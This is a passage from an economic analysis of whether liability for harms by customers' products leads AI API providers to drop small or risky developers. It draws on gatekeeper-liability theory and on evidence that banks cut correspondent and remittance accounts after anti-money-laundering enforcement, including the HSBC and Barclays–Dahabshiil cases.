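For the same reason, the toy maker's break-even revenue of $10,400 is misleading if the firm reaches it by selling more rabbits. Each extra dollar of revenue would then bring the provider 50 cents of margin and about $1.67 of expected liability. A surcharge would work better, because adding $3,700 to the present bill would let the provider break even without increasing the number of children who talk to the rabbits.

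### Checking costs and expected liability

The provider might drop both small firms, for different reasons. A fixed checking cost drives out small customers, however harmless, because it doesn't shrink with the bill, while expected liability drives out risky uses. With the automated check, the provider would keep the estate agents' firm until the possible loss passed $130 million, but would drop the toy maker at $1.3 million.

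The two causes would lead providers to cut off different customers. If the cause were the cost of checks, small customers of every kind would lose access, and a firm could keep its access by spending more. If it were expected liability, the cut-offs would be concentrated in certain products, such as toys or medical advice, and would include some medium-sized firms that couldn't cover a large award. Cheaper checks would help the estate agents' firm but not the toy maker, whose problem is the $5,000 in expected liability.

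Liability can also raise the checking cost indirectly. A provider that worried only about damages would never spend $2,000 to avoid an expected loss of $50. It would if a regulator required the check for every customer regardless of risk, and it might if it feared that a court applying a negligence rule would treat a missing check as carelessness. American courts often weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent, and by that test the check is plainly excessive. But the provider has to guess in advance how a jury will view a missing check after a child has been hurt. It can avoid that risk by dropping the customer and giving up the $1,250 it would have earned.

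### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the provider knows *q*, but in practice the provider sees a company name, a card number and perhaps a system prompt. Suppose the toy makers' 1 in 1,000 is an average. Half of them are careful, with an expected liability of $500 each, and half are reckless, with $9,500. The provider would net $800 a year from each careful toy maker and lose money on each reckless one. Since half of applicants are careful, a test that told the two groups apart perfectly would be worth $400 per applicant. If the test costs more than that, the provider does better by refusing all toy makers, including the careful ones. This is called de-risking, and it happens only when a class of customers is risky and telling its members apart is expensive.

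The formula also treats a tiny chance of an enormous loss as equivalent to its average. Suppose the estate agents' firm carries, besides its ordinary risk, a 1 in 10 million chance of a $10 billion award, perhaps because a criminal could use its account for something much worse than property listings. That adds $1,000 to the expected cost, twenty times the ordinary liability, and leaves the provider $250. But nobody can measure a chance that small, so a cautious lawyer and a hopeful sales manager could defend very different estimates. The provider should drop the firm at once if the true chance is 1 in a million, but can almost ignore the risk if it is 1 in 100 million.

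Ordinary accidents are easier for a provider to absorb. With a million customers like the estate agents' firm, it would expect ten accidents a year, costing $50 million in total, and would have $1.25 billion left after paying for them. But losses average out like this only if they are independent. A flaw in one model could injure people through thousands of products in the same week, which would worry insurers as much as the provider.

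A customer's conduct can also hurt a provider's business by damaging its reputation. If a toy built on the provider's model gave a child dangerous advice, the provider could lose a hospital contract over the news coverage, even if the toy firm paid all the damages. A provider could therefore stop serving toy makers even in a country where it had no liability.

A provider may also gain if a small customer grows. If one ordinary small firm in a thousand becomes as large as the large customer in the table, the chance of that growth is worth about $1,450 per small firm for each year the grown firm stays. One such year more than covers the $550 lost on a manual check. This gives providers a strong reason to accept unprofitable start-ups, provided that the successful ones don't move to a rival. The reason is much weaker for the toy maker, because a toy maker that grows a thousandfold also brings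 a thousand times as many conversations with children.

### Making one company answer for another

Economists and lawyers have studied this kind of decision for decades, mostly for accountants, banks and online marketplaces. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) used the term "gatekeeper liability" for liability placed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. For example, an auditor can refuse to sign a company's accounts, and the company then struggles to sell its shares.

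The usual justification for gatekeeper liability is that gatekeepers can be a cheap way to prevent harm. Huang, in a University of Chicago dissertation, explains that fines do little to deter wrongdoers who can't pay them, and that catching more wrongdoers is expensive for governments. As Huang summarizes Kraakman, a suitable gatekeeper must be able to stop the misconduct and must do so at a lower cost than the state. An AI provider can stop the rabbit from talking, but the cost depends on whether software can find the reckless system prompt or a person has to read it. The provider also differs from an auditor because its own model composed the answer about the pink tablets, so some of its liability is for its own product. Only the part that comes from the toy firm's choices is gatekeeper liability.

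Gatekeepers can respond to liability by raising prices instead of refusing customers, but Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, warned that higher prices "may drive out only law-abiding clients". Suppose the provider can't tell careful toy makers from reckless ones and charges all of them the $3,700 surcharge. The careful firms have already spent their money on testing and filters, so they can't afford it and leave. The reckless firms stay. Each of them carries $9,500 of expected liability, so the provider now loses $4,500 on every toy maker it serves. It would have to raise the surcharge to $8,200 to break even on them. Hamdani also expected liability to make gatekeepers monitor their clients and prevent misconduct, so the result depends on how well monitoring works.

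Competition between gatekeepers can make them too strict. Huang describes two banks that both check clients to a sensible standard. If one becomes visibly stricter, criminals move to the other, which then has a worse set of clients and must become stricter too. Both end up paying for more checking than society needs, and neither drives its criminals to the other for long. The argument depends on checks burdening wrongdoers more than honest clients. AI providers could fall into the same pattern. If one banned children's toys, reckless toy makers would apply to the others, raising the average risk of toy makers there.

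Tuch (2017) notes in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* that gatekeepers depend financially on the clients whose conduct they must monitor. In the table, closing the large customer's account would cost the provider almost $1.45 million a year, which gives it a strong incentive to accept that customer's explanations. A provider may therefore be too strict with small customers and too lenient with large ones.

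### The bank that reported everything

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) mathematically models what happens when the penalty on banks for failing to report suspicious transactions is too large.

In the model, a bank handles a transfer that may or may not be money laundering. It can pay to monitor the transfer, which gives it an imperfect signal, and it can then pay to file a report. The report flags the transfer as suspicious but doesn't indicate how suspicious it is. The government decides how hard to investigate based on whether it received a report. It fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank didn't report, but never for reporting an innocent transfer.

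If the fine is very low, the bank doesn't monitor transfers. If the fine is moderate, the bank monitors them and reports only those that look suspicious, provided that reporting is expensive enough compared with monitoring. Above a certain ceiling, it reports every transfer, however innocent it looks, because a report costs less than the expected fine. The ceiling is the cost of a report divided by the chance that an innocent-looking transfer will lead to a fine. If a report costs $100, one innocent-looking transfer in 10,000 is really laundering, and the government would uncover one in ten of those, the ceiling is $10 million.

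If a bank reports every transfer, the government can't use the reports to decide which transfers to investigate. In the model, the rate of successful prosecutions is then the same as if the bank reported nothing, and society is worse off than with no fine because someone still has to pay for the monitoring and the reports. Takáts therefore recommended lower fines, a temporary safe harbour for banks with good reporting records, and a fee for each report to discourage unnecessary ones.

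The evidence for the model is mixed. Takáts noted that American fines and reports both rose steeply from the late 1990s, while money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But many other things changed in those years, including the government's priorities after the attacks of September 2001. Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, found that in most countries reports increased and the quality of information fell, but that the Netherlands avoided this problem. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not confined to low-quality ones. This shows that pressure can improve reporting, but it doesn't rule out the ceiling, because inspections are milder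 than very large fines.

The bank in Takáts's model can't close an account, so the model doesn't directly address exclusion. The same one-sided penalty applies to AI providers, though. A provider may owe millions if it keeps a dangerous customer, but it loses only its profit on the account if it drops a harmless one. On a $3,000 account, that profit does little to deter the provider from dropping the customer.

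### When the provider should pay most of the loss

The model in Hua and Spier's *Holding Platforms Liable* (2024) comes closest to the API provider's position. In it, a platform charges firms a fee for each transaction with a user. Some firms are safe and some are harmful, and only the firm knows which it is. A harmful firm gains more from each transaction than a safe one, but the harm it causes exceeds that gain. The platform can raise its fee to deter harmful firms or pay for audits that find and block them.

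Invented numbers can illustrate this result. A safe firm gains $8 from each dealing and causes $1,000 of harm once in a thousand dealings, an average of $1 per dealing. A harmful firm gains $10 from each dealing and causes the same harm once in fifty, an average of $20 per dealing. Neither firm can pay damages.

If the platform owes nothing, it charges $8, serves both kinds of firm and audits nobody. Raising the fee above $8 would drive the safe firms away first, which is Hamdani's problem again, so only audits can help. If the platform must pay the full $1,000 for each harm, a dealing by a harmful firm brings it $8 in fees and costs it $20 in expected damages, so it loses $12. Society loses only $10, because the firm's $10 gain offsets half of the expected harm. The platform therefore spends more on audits than society's loss justifies. If it must pay $900 per harm instead, its expected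 damages fall to $18 and its loss to $10, the same as society's, so it audits as much as it should.

If firms could pay about $105 or more towards each $1,000 harm, the platform could deter the harmful ones by raising its fee, because they would leave first. If firms could pay for all the harm they caused, there would be no need to hold the platform liable. Hua and Spier thus make a good case for holding providers liable for judgment-proof customers, who are also the customers that providers are most likely to drop.

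They also consider marketplaces where users choose whether to buy. If buyers understand the danger and can see how carefully the marketplace checks its sellers, they pay less for risky goods, so the marketplace already has a reason to check. Liability then adds little and can make matters worse. The rabbit doesn't fit that case because a six-year-old can't judge the risk, and her parents can't see the system prompt or the provider's checks.

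Two features of Hua and Spier's model make it too favorable to liability on the question of small developers' access. All firms are the same size, so a fixed checking cost never drives out the small ones. The basic version also assumes that the platform never blocks a safe firm by mistake. Hua and Spier relax the second assumption and find that mistakes call for at least as much liability, because a platform that loses fees when it blocks safe firms audits too little. But their platform sets its fee high enough to take everything a safe firm gains, so it loses as much as society does when it blocks one. An AI provider sells tokens at a list price and collects only part of what a good product earns, so it has less reason to avoid mistaken blocks.

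Hua and Spier's basic model also treats each firm's risk as fixed, but a toy firm can reduce its risk by writing a better system prompt. Zennyo (2023), in *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?*, lets sellers choose how much to invest in safety and finds that they invest less when the platform shares liability. Making the platform liable may therefore help or hurt consumers, and is more likely to help when the platform faces competition. This objection matters most for customers with money to lose, because a firm with $40,000 in the bank already ignores most of a $5 million loss that it couldn't pay.

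### The case for exclusion

Refusing a customer is sometimes the right result. Suppose the $5 million in the toy maker's case is the full harm to the injured child, so that the firm causes $5,000 of expected harm a year. If the provider's margin, the firm's profit and the pleasure families get from the rabbit beyond its price total $3,500, people are better off overall without the rabbit, and liability should lead the provider to refuse the firm.

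If those benefits came to $20,000, the rabbit would be worth having despite the danger. The provider would still lose $3,700 by serving its maker, because most of the $20,000 goes to other people. A firm that earned enough could solve this by offering to pay the surcharge, but not if the provider has a fixed price list, the firm is too new to have cash, or the benefit goes mainly to families who would not pay more for a toy. If many injured people never sue, or the law makes the provider pay for only part of the harm, the provider will instead keep customers that do more harm than good.

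This argument does little to justify dropping the estate agents' firm. With the automated check, serving the firm leaves $1,250 a year after subtracting expected harm, not counting any profit the firm itself makes. If a compulsory manual check drives the firm out, society loses all of that to avoid $50 of harm.

Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, argue that the danger of discouraging useful services should influence whether the law requires proof of fault and how much a platform has to pay, but should not rule out liability. They also think platforms can now use AI to monitor for harm automatically, which means a low *F* in the formula. This helps the estate agents' firm only if courts and regulators accept automated checks as sufficient, rather than requiring a person to do the checking.

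Even for the toy maker, the argument for exclusion holds only if exclusion takes the rabbit off the market. If the firm switches to an open model, the $5,000 of expected harm remains.

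## What banks did when they had to answer for their clients

Banks had to decide whether a client was worth the risk long before AI providers did, and there is plenty of evidence from the 2010s about which clients they dropped. Most of it concerns correspondent banks and the high-street banks that held accounts for money transfer operators.

### What the bank in the middle can see

Suppose a hardware shop on a Caribbean island owes a supplier in Miami $8,000 for paint. The shop uses a small local bank, which keeps its dollars in an account at a large New York bank, known as its correspondent. The local bank takes the money from the shop's account and sends the New York bank an instruction through SWIFT, the messaging network that carries most international payment orders. The New York bank deducts $8,000 from the local bank's account, pays the supplier's bank and earns a few dollars.

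The New York bank knows a fair amount about the local bank, because it opened the account and can ask about owners, licences and controls. It knows almost nothing about the shop beyond the name and address in the message, so it can't tell whether the shop bought paint or the owner is moving money for a cocaine dealer. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2012) in its case against the British bank HSBC explains that correspondent accounts count as high risk for this reason. For years the New York bank might not even have had the shop's name, because one common type of message between banks didn't require it.

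### What the rules demand

The Bank Secrecy Act, the main American anti-money-laundering law, requires the New York bank to run a system for catching drug money, with written controls, a person in charge of them, regular staff training and independent audits. The bank isn't automatically liable when such money passes through the account.

A foreign bank's account needs further checks. The New York bank has to consider what business the local bank does and in which market, what the account is for, how long the two have dealt with each other, how well the island's authorities supervise its banks, and what it can reasonably find out about the local bank's anti-money-laundering record. The rule is closer to negligence than to strict liability, since a bank with good controls can process a criminal's payment without breaking the law. But regulators often judge those controls after a laundering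 scheme has been discovered, when the warning signs are easier to see.

The rules are least clear about whether banks must check their clients' customers. In the World Bank's *Withdrawal from Correspondent Banking* (2015), large banks said they had no explicit legal duty to do so, but thought a risk-based approach might require it in some circumstances. The World Bank found that this uncertainty led banks to err on the side of caution, and it asked supervisors to clarify when, if ever, the duty applied.

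### HSBC's $1.9 billion

HSBC's American bank held a correspondent account for its sister bank in Mexico. Under a formal policy, it did no due diligence on banks in its own group, although the law made no exception for them. It also put Mexico in the lowest of its four risk categories, despite years of official warnings about drug money there. Its monitoring software therefore skipped more than 316,000 transfers from HSBC Mexico, worth over $670 billion, between 2006 and May 2009.

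The software did flag some payments from other places. In early 2008 four employees were reviewing between 13,000 and 15,000 alerts a month, which left them about three minutes for each. Another unit, which bought and sold banknotes in bulk, had one or two compliance officers to watch 500 to 600 customers. Traffickers in Mexico deposited cash in boxes they had built to fit the bank's teller windows. At least $881 million in drug money passed through the American bank.

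In the December 2012 settlement, HSBC forfeited $1.256 billion and agreed to pay another $665 million in civil penalties, according to the US Department of Justice's announcement of the deal. Part of the money was for breaking sanctions on Iran, Sudan and other countries, so the total overstates the penalty for the laundering alone.

A conviction could have harmed HSBC far more, because under American law a national bank convicted of crimes under the Bank Secrecy Act can lose its charter, which is its licence to operate. Prosecutors filed criminal charges but agreed to put them on hold for five years, reserving the right to prosecute if HSBC broke the agreement. According to *Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee that the committee never adopted, the Justice Department's money laundering section had recommended prosecution, but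 senior officials overruled it because they feared the effect on the financial system. A medium-sized bank couldn't count on the same leniency, so the threat to its licence may have been more believable.

HSBC responded by spending heavily on controls. Its American bank had 92 full-time anti-money-laundering (AML) employees in January 2010 and about 880 in May 2012. It spent $244 million on AML work in 2011, roughly nine times its 2009 spending, and bought a system that monitored every transfer and could be used to look at a "customer's customer". It also ended 109 correspondent relationships "for risk reasons" and left the banknote business.

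The US Department of Justice lists those 109 exits among HSBC's remedial measures, along with new staff and software. A compliance officer at another bank could reasonably conclude that prosecutors give credit for dropping clients. The list doesn't show how many of the 109 banks had done anything suspicious and how many were merely small or in a country considered high-risk.

Still, HSBC is a poor example of a careful bank punished for a client's crimes. It admitted to wilful failures over several years, and its most dangerous client was another company in the HSBC group. A bank with decent controls had much less to fear from American prosecutors, although HSBC's $1.9 billion settlement might still have worried it.

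### Why a small bank costs as much to check

The New York bank has to ask the same questions about the island's bank as about a large German one. An analyst reads the ownership records, studies the country's laws and supervisors, looks for past offences and writes a risk assessment. Some of this work costs the New York bank more for the small client, because it can spread the cost of studying German banking supervision over dozens of German clients, but the cost of studying a small island's supervision over perhaps only two.

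Suppose, using invented figures, that the yearly review of a client bank costs $40,000 and the New York bank clears $4 on each payment after other costs. A German bank that sends a million payments a year covers its review in four days. The island's bank sends 5,000 payments, which bring in $20,000, so the New York bank loses $20,000 a year on this client even if every payment is honest. The New York bank would break even if the number of payments or the margin on each doubled.

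Monitoring costs grow with the number of payments because somebody has to read the alerts. The review also became more demanding in these years. All the bankers interviewed for the World Bank's *The Decline in Access to Correspondent Banking Services in Emerging Markets* (2018) said that correspondent accounts had become much more expensive to maintain and needed larger volumes and fees to be viable. A correspondent can sometimes make up the loss by selling the client other services, such as loans or currency trading, but it has fewer chances to do so in a small country.

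### How many relationships disappeared

Accuity, a company that sells data about banks, counted 25 percent fewer correspondent relationships in 2016 than in 2009. The figure is often quoted, but it comes from Accuity's own commercial database, so outsiders can't easily check how the company decided that a relationship had ended.

The best public record comes from the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a group of central banks hosted by the Bank for International Settlements. The CPMI used monthly SWIFT data covering more than 200 jurisdictions to count "active correspondents". If banks in Belize exchange messages with three banks in the United States and two in Britain, Belize has five. A London bank that deals with Belize, Fiji and Tonga is counted three times, so the total measures links rather than banks.

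Rice and von Peter (2020), in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, found that correspondent banking links fell by 20 percent between 2011 and 2018. The CPMI's *Correspondent banking trends persisted in 2020, even as payment landscape changed* (2021) put the fall at about 25 percent by 2020. *Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific* (2023), an article in the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Bulletin*, put it at about 30 percent by 2022. Over the same period, the number of payments rose by 61 percent and their value by 37 percent. The series stops there because the CPMI had promised annual reviews only until 2023.

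Every part of the world lost links, but some lost far more than others. These figures from the CPMI (2023) count the banks abroad that received payment messages from each area:

| Area | Change in all links, 2011–22 | Change in dollar links, 2011–22 | Links left in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanesia (Fiji, Vanuatu and neighbours) | −63% | −76% | 564 |
| Polynesia (Samoa, Tonga and neighbours) | −54% | −66% | 292 |
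| Caribbean | −52% | −51% | 1,596 |
| South America | −51% | −54% | 2,330 |
| Northern Europe | −36% | −42% | 18,427 |
| Western Africa | −23% | −30% | 2,216 |
| Northern America | −19% | −19% | 8,709 |

Northern Europe lost 36 percent of its banking links, a larger share than western Africa, which includes some of the world's poorest countries. Small islands had the worst losses. The losses in northern Europe suggest that much of the decline had little to do with dangerous clients, since few bankers consider Denmark as great a money-laundering risk as Mexico.

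The series doesn't show who ended a link or why. A link also drops out of the count if the two banks stop sending each other messages, even if the account is still open. Payments sent outside SWIFT aren't included.

Researchers can use surveys to ask why banks withdrew, but surveys are less good at measuring how far banks withdrew. The World Bank (2015) ran two between April and October 2015, one on correspondent banking and one on the accounts of money transfer operators, and both confirmed that banks were withdrawing. The first covered 110 banking authorities, 20 large banks and 170 smaller banks. About half of the authorities, a slightly larger share of the smaller banks and 75 percent of the large banks reported a decline in correspondent relationships.

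That last number represents about 15 banks and includes any that reported a decline, whether they closed five accounts or five hundred. The World Bank warned that the exercise was not a comprehensive quantitative survey. The Center for Global Development's *Two World Bank Surveys Provide (Imperfect) Evidence that De-risking Might Be Hurting* (2015) nevertheless treats both surveys as crucial evidence that de-risking was real.

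Two years later the IFC (2017), the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, found that 27 percent of the banks it surveyed had seen a decline, as had 35 percent of those in Sub-Saharan Africa. The IFC had surveyed a different group of banks, its own clients in emerging markets, so the drop from half to 27 percent doesn't show that the problem was easing.

The 2018 World Bank study covered fewer countries in more depth. Between April and November 2017, World Bank staff interviewed banks, authorities and money transfer operators in Bangladesh, Guatemala, Jamaica, Mexico, the Philippines, Samoa, South Africa and Tonga. All eight countries reported cases of de-risking. The World Bank had promised confidentiality, so it attributed its published findings only to "one country" or "a few countries", and readers can't compare what the bankers said with the payment data for the same country.

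AML rules also put banks at risk outside correspondent banking. In a 2018 report, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated from a survey that 80 percent of banks along the Mexican border had closed accounts for reasons related to money laundering risk. The same share, with a margin of error of 11 points, had limited or refused accounts for types of customer that drew heavier AML oversight. The closures could largely reflect good risk management, but restricting accounts by type of customer is closer to de-risking.

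### Who was dropped

The World Bank reported that more than 69 percent of the authorities that responded to the correspondent banking survey named remittance companies, including money transfer operators, among those affected. Small and medium-sized domestic banks and exporters came next. Each of these kinds of client brings a large bank little revenue, and remittance companies also handle a lot of cash.

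Many money transfer operators lost their accounts because correspondent banks they had never dealt with told their local banks to stop serving them. Correspondents gave such instructions to some local banks in almost all of the eight countries in the World Bank study. A local bank that refused risked losing its access to dollars, which was worth far more to it than any operator's account. In southern Africa, correspondents put similar pressure on pan-African banks to stop supplying foreign currency and doing certain other business in neighbouring countries.

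Currency exchange shops also lost bank accounts. In one of the eight countries, the share with foreign currency accounts at local banks fell from 80 percent at the end of 2014 to 51 percent by 2017. Charities had trouble sending money to war zones and other dangerous places, according to earlier work by British charities, banks and the government that the World Bank cites. Banks considered these countries the most risky.

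In the South Pacific, banks that operated in only one country lost more than regional and international banks did. A branch of a large Australian bank can make dollar payments through its parent company, which has its own compliance department and plenty of other business to offer a correspondent. Locally owned banks have neither, and two small ones in Tonga lost their US dollar accounts.

Still, the 2018 study found that global banks had dropped some local banks while training others in the same country, which is hard to explain if they objected only to the country. Some exits were also clearly justified. One prominent bank lost all its foreign correspondent banks after its top managers were dismissed for money laundering and corruption.

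### Barclays and Dahabshiil

The best-known dispute concerned money sent from Britain to Somalia. Years of civil conflict had wrecked the country's banking sector, and large firms such as Western Union didn't operate there. Families relied on specialist operators such as Dahabshiil, one of the largest. Estimates of remittances to Somalia range from about a quarter to half of its economy.

According to Mondaq (2014), Barclays reviewed its dealings with money transfer businesses in late 2012 and early 2013 and decided to reduce them, particularly where clients were sending money to Somalia. In May 2013 it told Dahabshiil that it would close the company's account. By the usual count, more than 140 British remittance firms also faced account closures, though IBTimes UK's *Dahabshiil Wins Injunction Against Barclays Bank to Keep Money Flowing to Somalia* put the number at 250.

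Barclays said in reply to a public petition that it feared it might unknowingly help launderers or terrorists and could then be "punished by our regulators and potentially fined". It pointed to other global banks that had paid hundreds of millions, as the Associated Press (2013) reported. This argument concerned the whole line of business and would have applied even to a remittance firm with perfect records. Dahabshiil replied that its AML controls were robust. It had been a Barclays client for 15 years, according to FinTech Futures' *Barclays loses High Court battle on remittance closures*.

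Dahabshiil sued under competition law, claiming that Barclays was abusing a dominant position. On 5 November 2013 the High Court in London ordered Barclays to keep the account open until a trial (Brick Court Chambers, a group of barristers, *International money remitter wins interim injunction against Barclays*, 2013). Other remittance firms won similar orders in the same judgment. The judge did not decide whether Barclays had broken the law, because for this kind of order a court asks only whether there is a serious case to argue and which side would suffer more before the trial.

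The two companies settled in April 2014, before the case reached trial, and Barclays kept the account open for some months while Dahabshiil made other arrangements. The lawsuit had given Dahabshiil about a year to prepare for losing the account.

The claim was plausible partly because so many other banks had already left. The New Statesman (2013) reported that Barclays was the only bank still serving small operators like Dahabshiil. If a bank had dropped Dahabshiil earlier, when the firm could still have gone elsewhere, it would have been hard to accuse that bank of dominating the market. Competition law therefore gave remittance firms a way to challenge the last bank to leave, even though that bank had served them longer than its rivals had.

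### Lost relationships and lost access

When a correspondent closes a bank's account, the bank's customers may not notice, because the bank can move its payments to another correspondent if it has one. If it has none left, it can often pay through a bank that still does. The hardware shop's bank might open an account in Panama, at a bank with its own account in New York. The $8,000 would still reach Miami, but the New York bank's client would now be the Panamanian bank, and the New York bank would find it harder to see that the payment came from the shop.

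The data suggest that most of the lost relationships were survivable in this way. Links between banks fell by 20 percent from 2011 to 2018, but the number of corridors (pairs of countries with at least one payment from one to the other) fell by only 10 percent, from about 10,800 to 9,800. In the CPMI's *New correspondent banking data*, which covers roughly the same period, most jurisdictions still had more than 100 active correspondent relationships.

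Rice and von Peter also looked for indirect payment routes. They used records of the deposits that banks hold with foreign banks, which a bank needs to make payments abroad. Of nearly 46,000 possible pairs of countries in 2018, at least 14 percent had a direct connection. Another 74 percent could connect through one other country, and 6 percent needed two. Only eight destinations couldn't receive money by any of these routes, and four Pacific islands couldn't send it either.

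This map showed possible routes, and a deposit in Frankfurt doesn't guarantee that the German bank will accept a particular payment from Vanuatu. No one can confirm from the CPMI's data that payments took the longer routes, because the data don't show which messages belong to the same payment. The map could also miss some direct connections, because only 47 countries reported their banks' deposits.

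A count of correspondent relationships can be misleading on its own. Fiji lost 66 percent of its relationships between 2011 and 2022, yet its payments rose by 43 percent in number and 61 percent in value. Timor-Leste lost 78 percent, and its payments grew even faster. *Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific* draws on International Monetary Fund reports that found no significant pressure on correspondent banking in either country. Part of the reason in Fiji is that most of its banks are large and foreign-owned. The article reports that all seven island countries it examined had kept enough correspondents to reach the rest of the world, but that some had few left to lose.

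Direct connections between banks became scarcer. A typical Caribbean country exchanged payment messages directly with about 35 other countries in 2011 and with 19 in 2022. Most banks that lost a correspondent told the World Bank in 2015 that they had found a replacement, though sometimes after a long search and on worse terms. In rare cases, according to the 2018 study, a bank nearly lost all access to the international financial system.

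Money transfer operators had fewer alternatives than banks when their accounts were closed. A bank can sometimes pay through another bank's correspondent, but an operator needs a local bank to take its cash and hold its money. Some operators in the 2018 study ran their business through personal bank accounts or paid commercial couriers to carry cash between countries. Their customers could still send money home, but that could end if a courier lost the cash or a bank noticed that a personal account was being used for business.

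## Whether liability caused the bank withdrawals, and what followed

In June 2014 *The Economist* reported that big banks were abandoning clients, lines of business and whole countries, and it blamed American prosecutions over money laundering, sanctions and terrorist financing. According to this explanation, which became the standard one, penalties such as HSBC's made bad clients more expensive and banks hired thousands of people to check their clients, so a client that brought in little money was no longer worth keeping. In the formula for a provider's decision, the expected liability and the checking cost *F* both rose while the revenue *R* stayed the same.

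Banks also had other reasons to shrink after the financial crisis of 2008. In *Heat versus Light*, Nance, Tsingou and Kay (2021) concluded that "substantial evidence contradicts" the standard explanation for the withdrawals. If they are right, the withdrawals are poor evidence that liability makes companies drop small clients.

### The case against the standard explanation

Nance and Tsingou are academics, and Kay works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. They first worked out when the debate over "de-risking" took place by searching Google queries, a news database and about 85,000 tweets for the word, interviewing officials and drawing on industry events they had attended. Of 2,170 news items that used the word alongside "laundering", 96 percent appeared after the start of 2014. They then compared this timeline with payment data, surveys and the record of fines.

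Links between banks were already disappearing in 2011, before HSBC's settlement and the larger penalties that followed. Nance and colleagues cite the International Monetary Fund, which traces the decline to the 2008 crisis. Regulators then made banks hold more capital and more assets they could sell quickly, which made correspondent banking less attractive, and global banks concentrated on their main markets. Newer payment companies also competed for the business.

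The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. The CPMI's series begins in January 2011, so it can't show when the decline started or whether it was slower before then. Banks also learn of an investigation, and can respond to it, long before the public reads about the fine. HSBC's American bank, for example, increased its AML staff almost tenfold before it settled.

Nance and colleagues based another argument on the World Bank's 2015 survey, in which different groups gave different reasons for the decline. Among large international banks, 95 percent named concerns about money laundering and terrorist financing, compared with 48 percent of banking authorities and 19 percent of the local and regional banks, which were usually the ones losing accounts. The authorities' most common answer, at 64 percent, was that the accounts weren't profitable enough.

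But an account can become unprofitable because its yearly review now costs $40,000. For *Broken Relationships* (2023), Borchert, De Haas and colleagues surveyed 91 local banks in 28 countries, mostly in eastern Europe, the former Soviet Union and North Africa, and offered them an answer that combined profitability and compliance costs. That answer, that the business didn't justify the cost of extra due diligence, was the most common, at 37 percent. Another 32 percent said correspondents had left because of stricter anti-money-laundering enforcement, and 3 percent mentioned weaker demand from their own customers. Like the local banks in the World Bank survey, these banks were guessing at their correspondents' motives.

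Nance and colleagues also question how much banks had to fear from AML rules. The International Monetary Fund estimated that AML failures accounted for only 16 percent of what banks had paid for misconduct, and many of the largest penalties were for breaking sanctions. This is a good reason not to expect much from relaxing AML rules alone. It is weaker evidence about liability in general, because a sanctions penalty also punishes a bank for payments it handled for clients. In June 2014, BNP Paribas agreed to pay $8.9 billion for violating American sanctions on Sudan, Cuba and Iran. A banker who closed a risky account the following month was reacting to liability, whether under AML or sanctions law.

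Their last point about fines is that HSBC's came to 0.07 percent of the bank's assets and followed years of serious violations. Assets are an odd measure of what a bank can pay, since they include customers' mortgages, which it can't spend. *The Weight of Compliance* (Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume, 2026) puts the fine at 8.7 percent of the previous year's pre-tax profit. HSBC could easily survive that, but a bank deciding about one small client compares the risk with what that client pays. The Caribbean bank in the earlier example brought its New York correspondent $20,000 a year. A 1 in 95,000 chance each year of a $1.9 billion penalty would have an expected cost of the same amount.

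### Who had reason to blame the rules

A bank that wants lighter regulation benefits if the public believes that regulation hurts charities and poor countries. Bankers are also more comfortable telling a client of 15 years that regulators forced the decision than that the client pays too little. Nance and Tsingou (2020), in *Who's driving the ship?*, argue that compliance professionals and other industry insiders pushed de-risking up the agenda through informal talk, before anyone had good data on it. If this was a campaign, it worked. By 2020 both American legislators and the European banking regulator were looking into de-risking as part of wider reviews of AML rules.

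Regulators, by contrast, had an interest in denying that banks were closing honest clients' accounts out of fear of them, since that would reflect badly on their own work. In March 2014 Thomas Curry, whose office supervised America's national banks, told an industry conference that risky clients called for stronger controls, "not a strategy of total avoidance". Later that year the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, said it was a misconception to treat de-risking as exclusively an anti-money-laundering issue.

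Curry was franker in a 2018 email to Nance about the enforcement cases of those years, writing that the prospect of criminal prosecution "was a major motivation for banks". His statement is more convincing than the same one from a bank because, as a former regulator, he had little to gain from making it.

Nance and Tsingou count de-risking as AML-driven only when the bank would have served the client if it hadn't feared regulators. Judging by the bank's stated reasons, Barclays' exit from the remittance business seems to meet this test, but outsiders can't observe what Barclays would have done under milder enforcement. Researchers can get closer to an answer by comparing places where AML pressure was strong with similar places where it was weaker.

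### Countries with weak controls

Rice and von Peter compared countries by the share of correspondents they lost between 2012 and 2018. The average loss was 24 percent. Countries that the FATF repeatedly listed as high-risk, because of poor controls on illicit money, lost 20 to 25 percentage points more. A country that scored 20 points worse on an index of perceived corruption lost about 4 percentage points more. Economic growth and rising trade reduced the losses.

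This supports the standard explanation, since correspondent banks withdrew most from the countries where AML rules made clients hardest to justify. The results also suggest that bank mergers were not a major cause. Most mergers between big banks happened before 2012, and growing concentration in a country's own banking market explained only 5 percent of the variation in losses. That effect disappeared when Rice and von Peter controlled for growth, corruption and similar factors.

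The size of a country's economy or population made little difference in most versions of the analysis. If fixed checking costs explained everything, small countries should have lost the most. However, a large country can have many tiny banks, and the analysis has no data on how much business each account brought in.

This kind of comparison can't fully separate AML deficiencies from a country's other troubles. The FATF's list has included Syria, Yemen and North Korea, which many banks would avoid under any rules. Time spent under American sanctions didn't have the expected effect, and Congo and South Sudan gained correspondents despite long-standing sanctions. More importantly, the analysis explains why some countries lost more correspondents than others, but not why the average country, with no FATF listing, lost so many. Rice and von Peter call their results preliminary.

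### Exporters whose banks lost a correspondent

BNP Paribas had set aside only $1.1 billion for the case that cost it $8.9 billion, so the penalty probably shocked other banks too. Borchert and colleagues found that the concentration of correspondents within each pair of countries hardly changed until 2014, then rose steadily as more banks left the business to their competitors. The overall number of links had been falling since at least 2011, so the fine may have sped up a withdrawal that had already begun.

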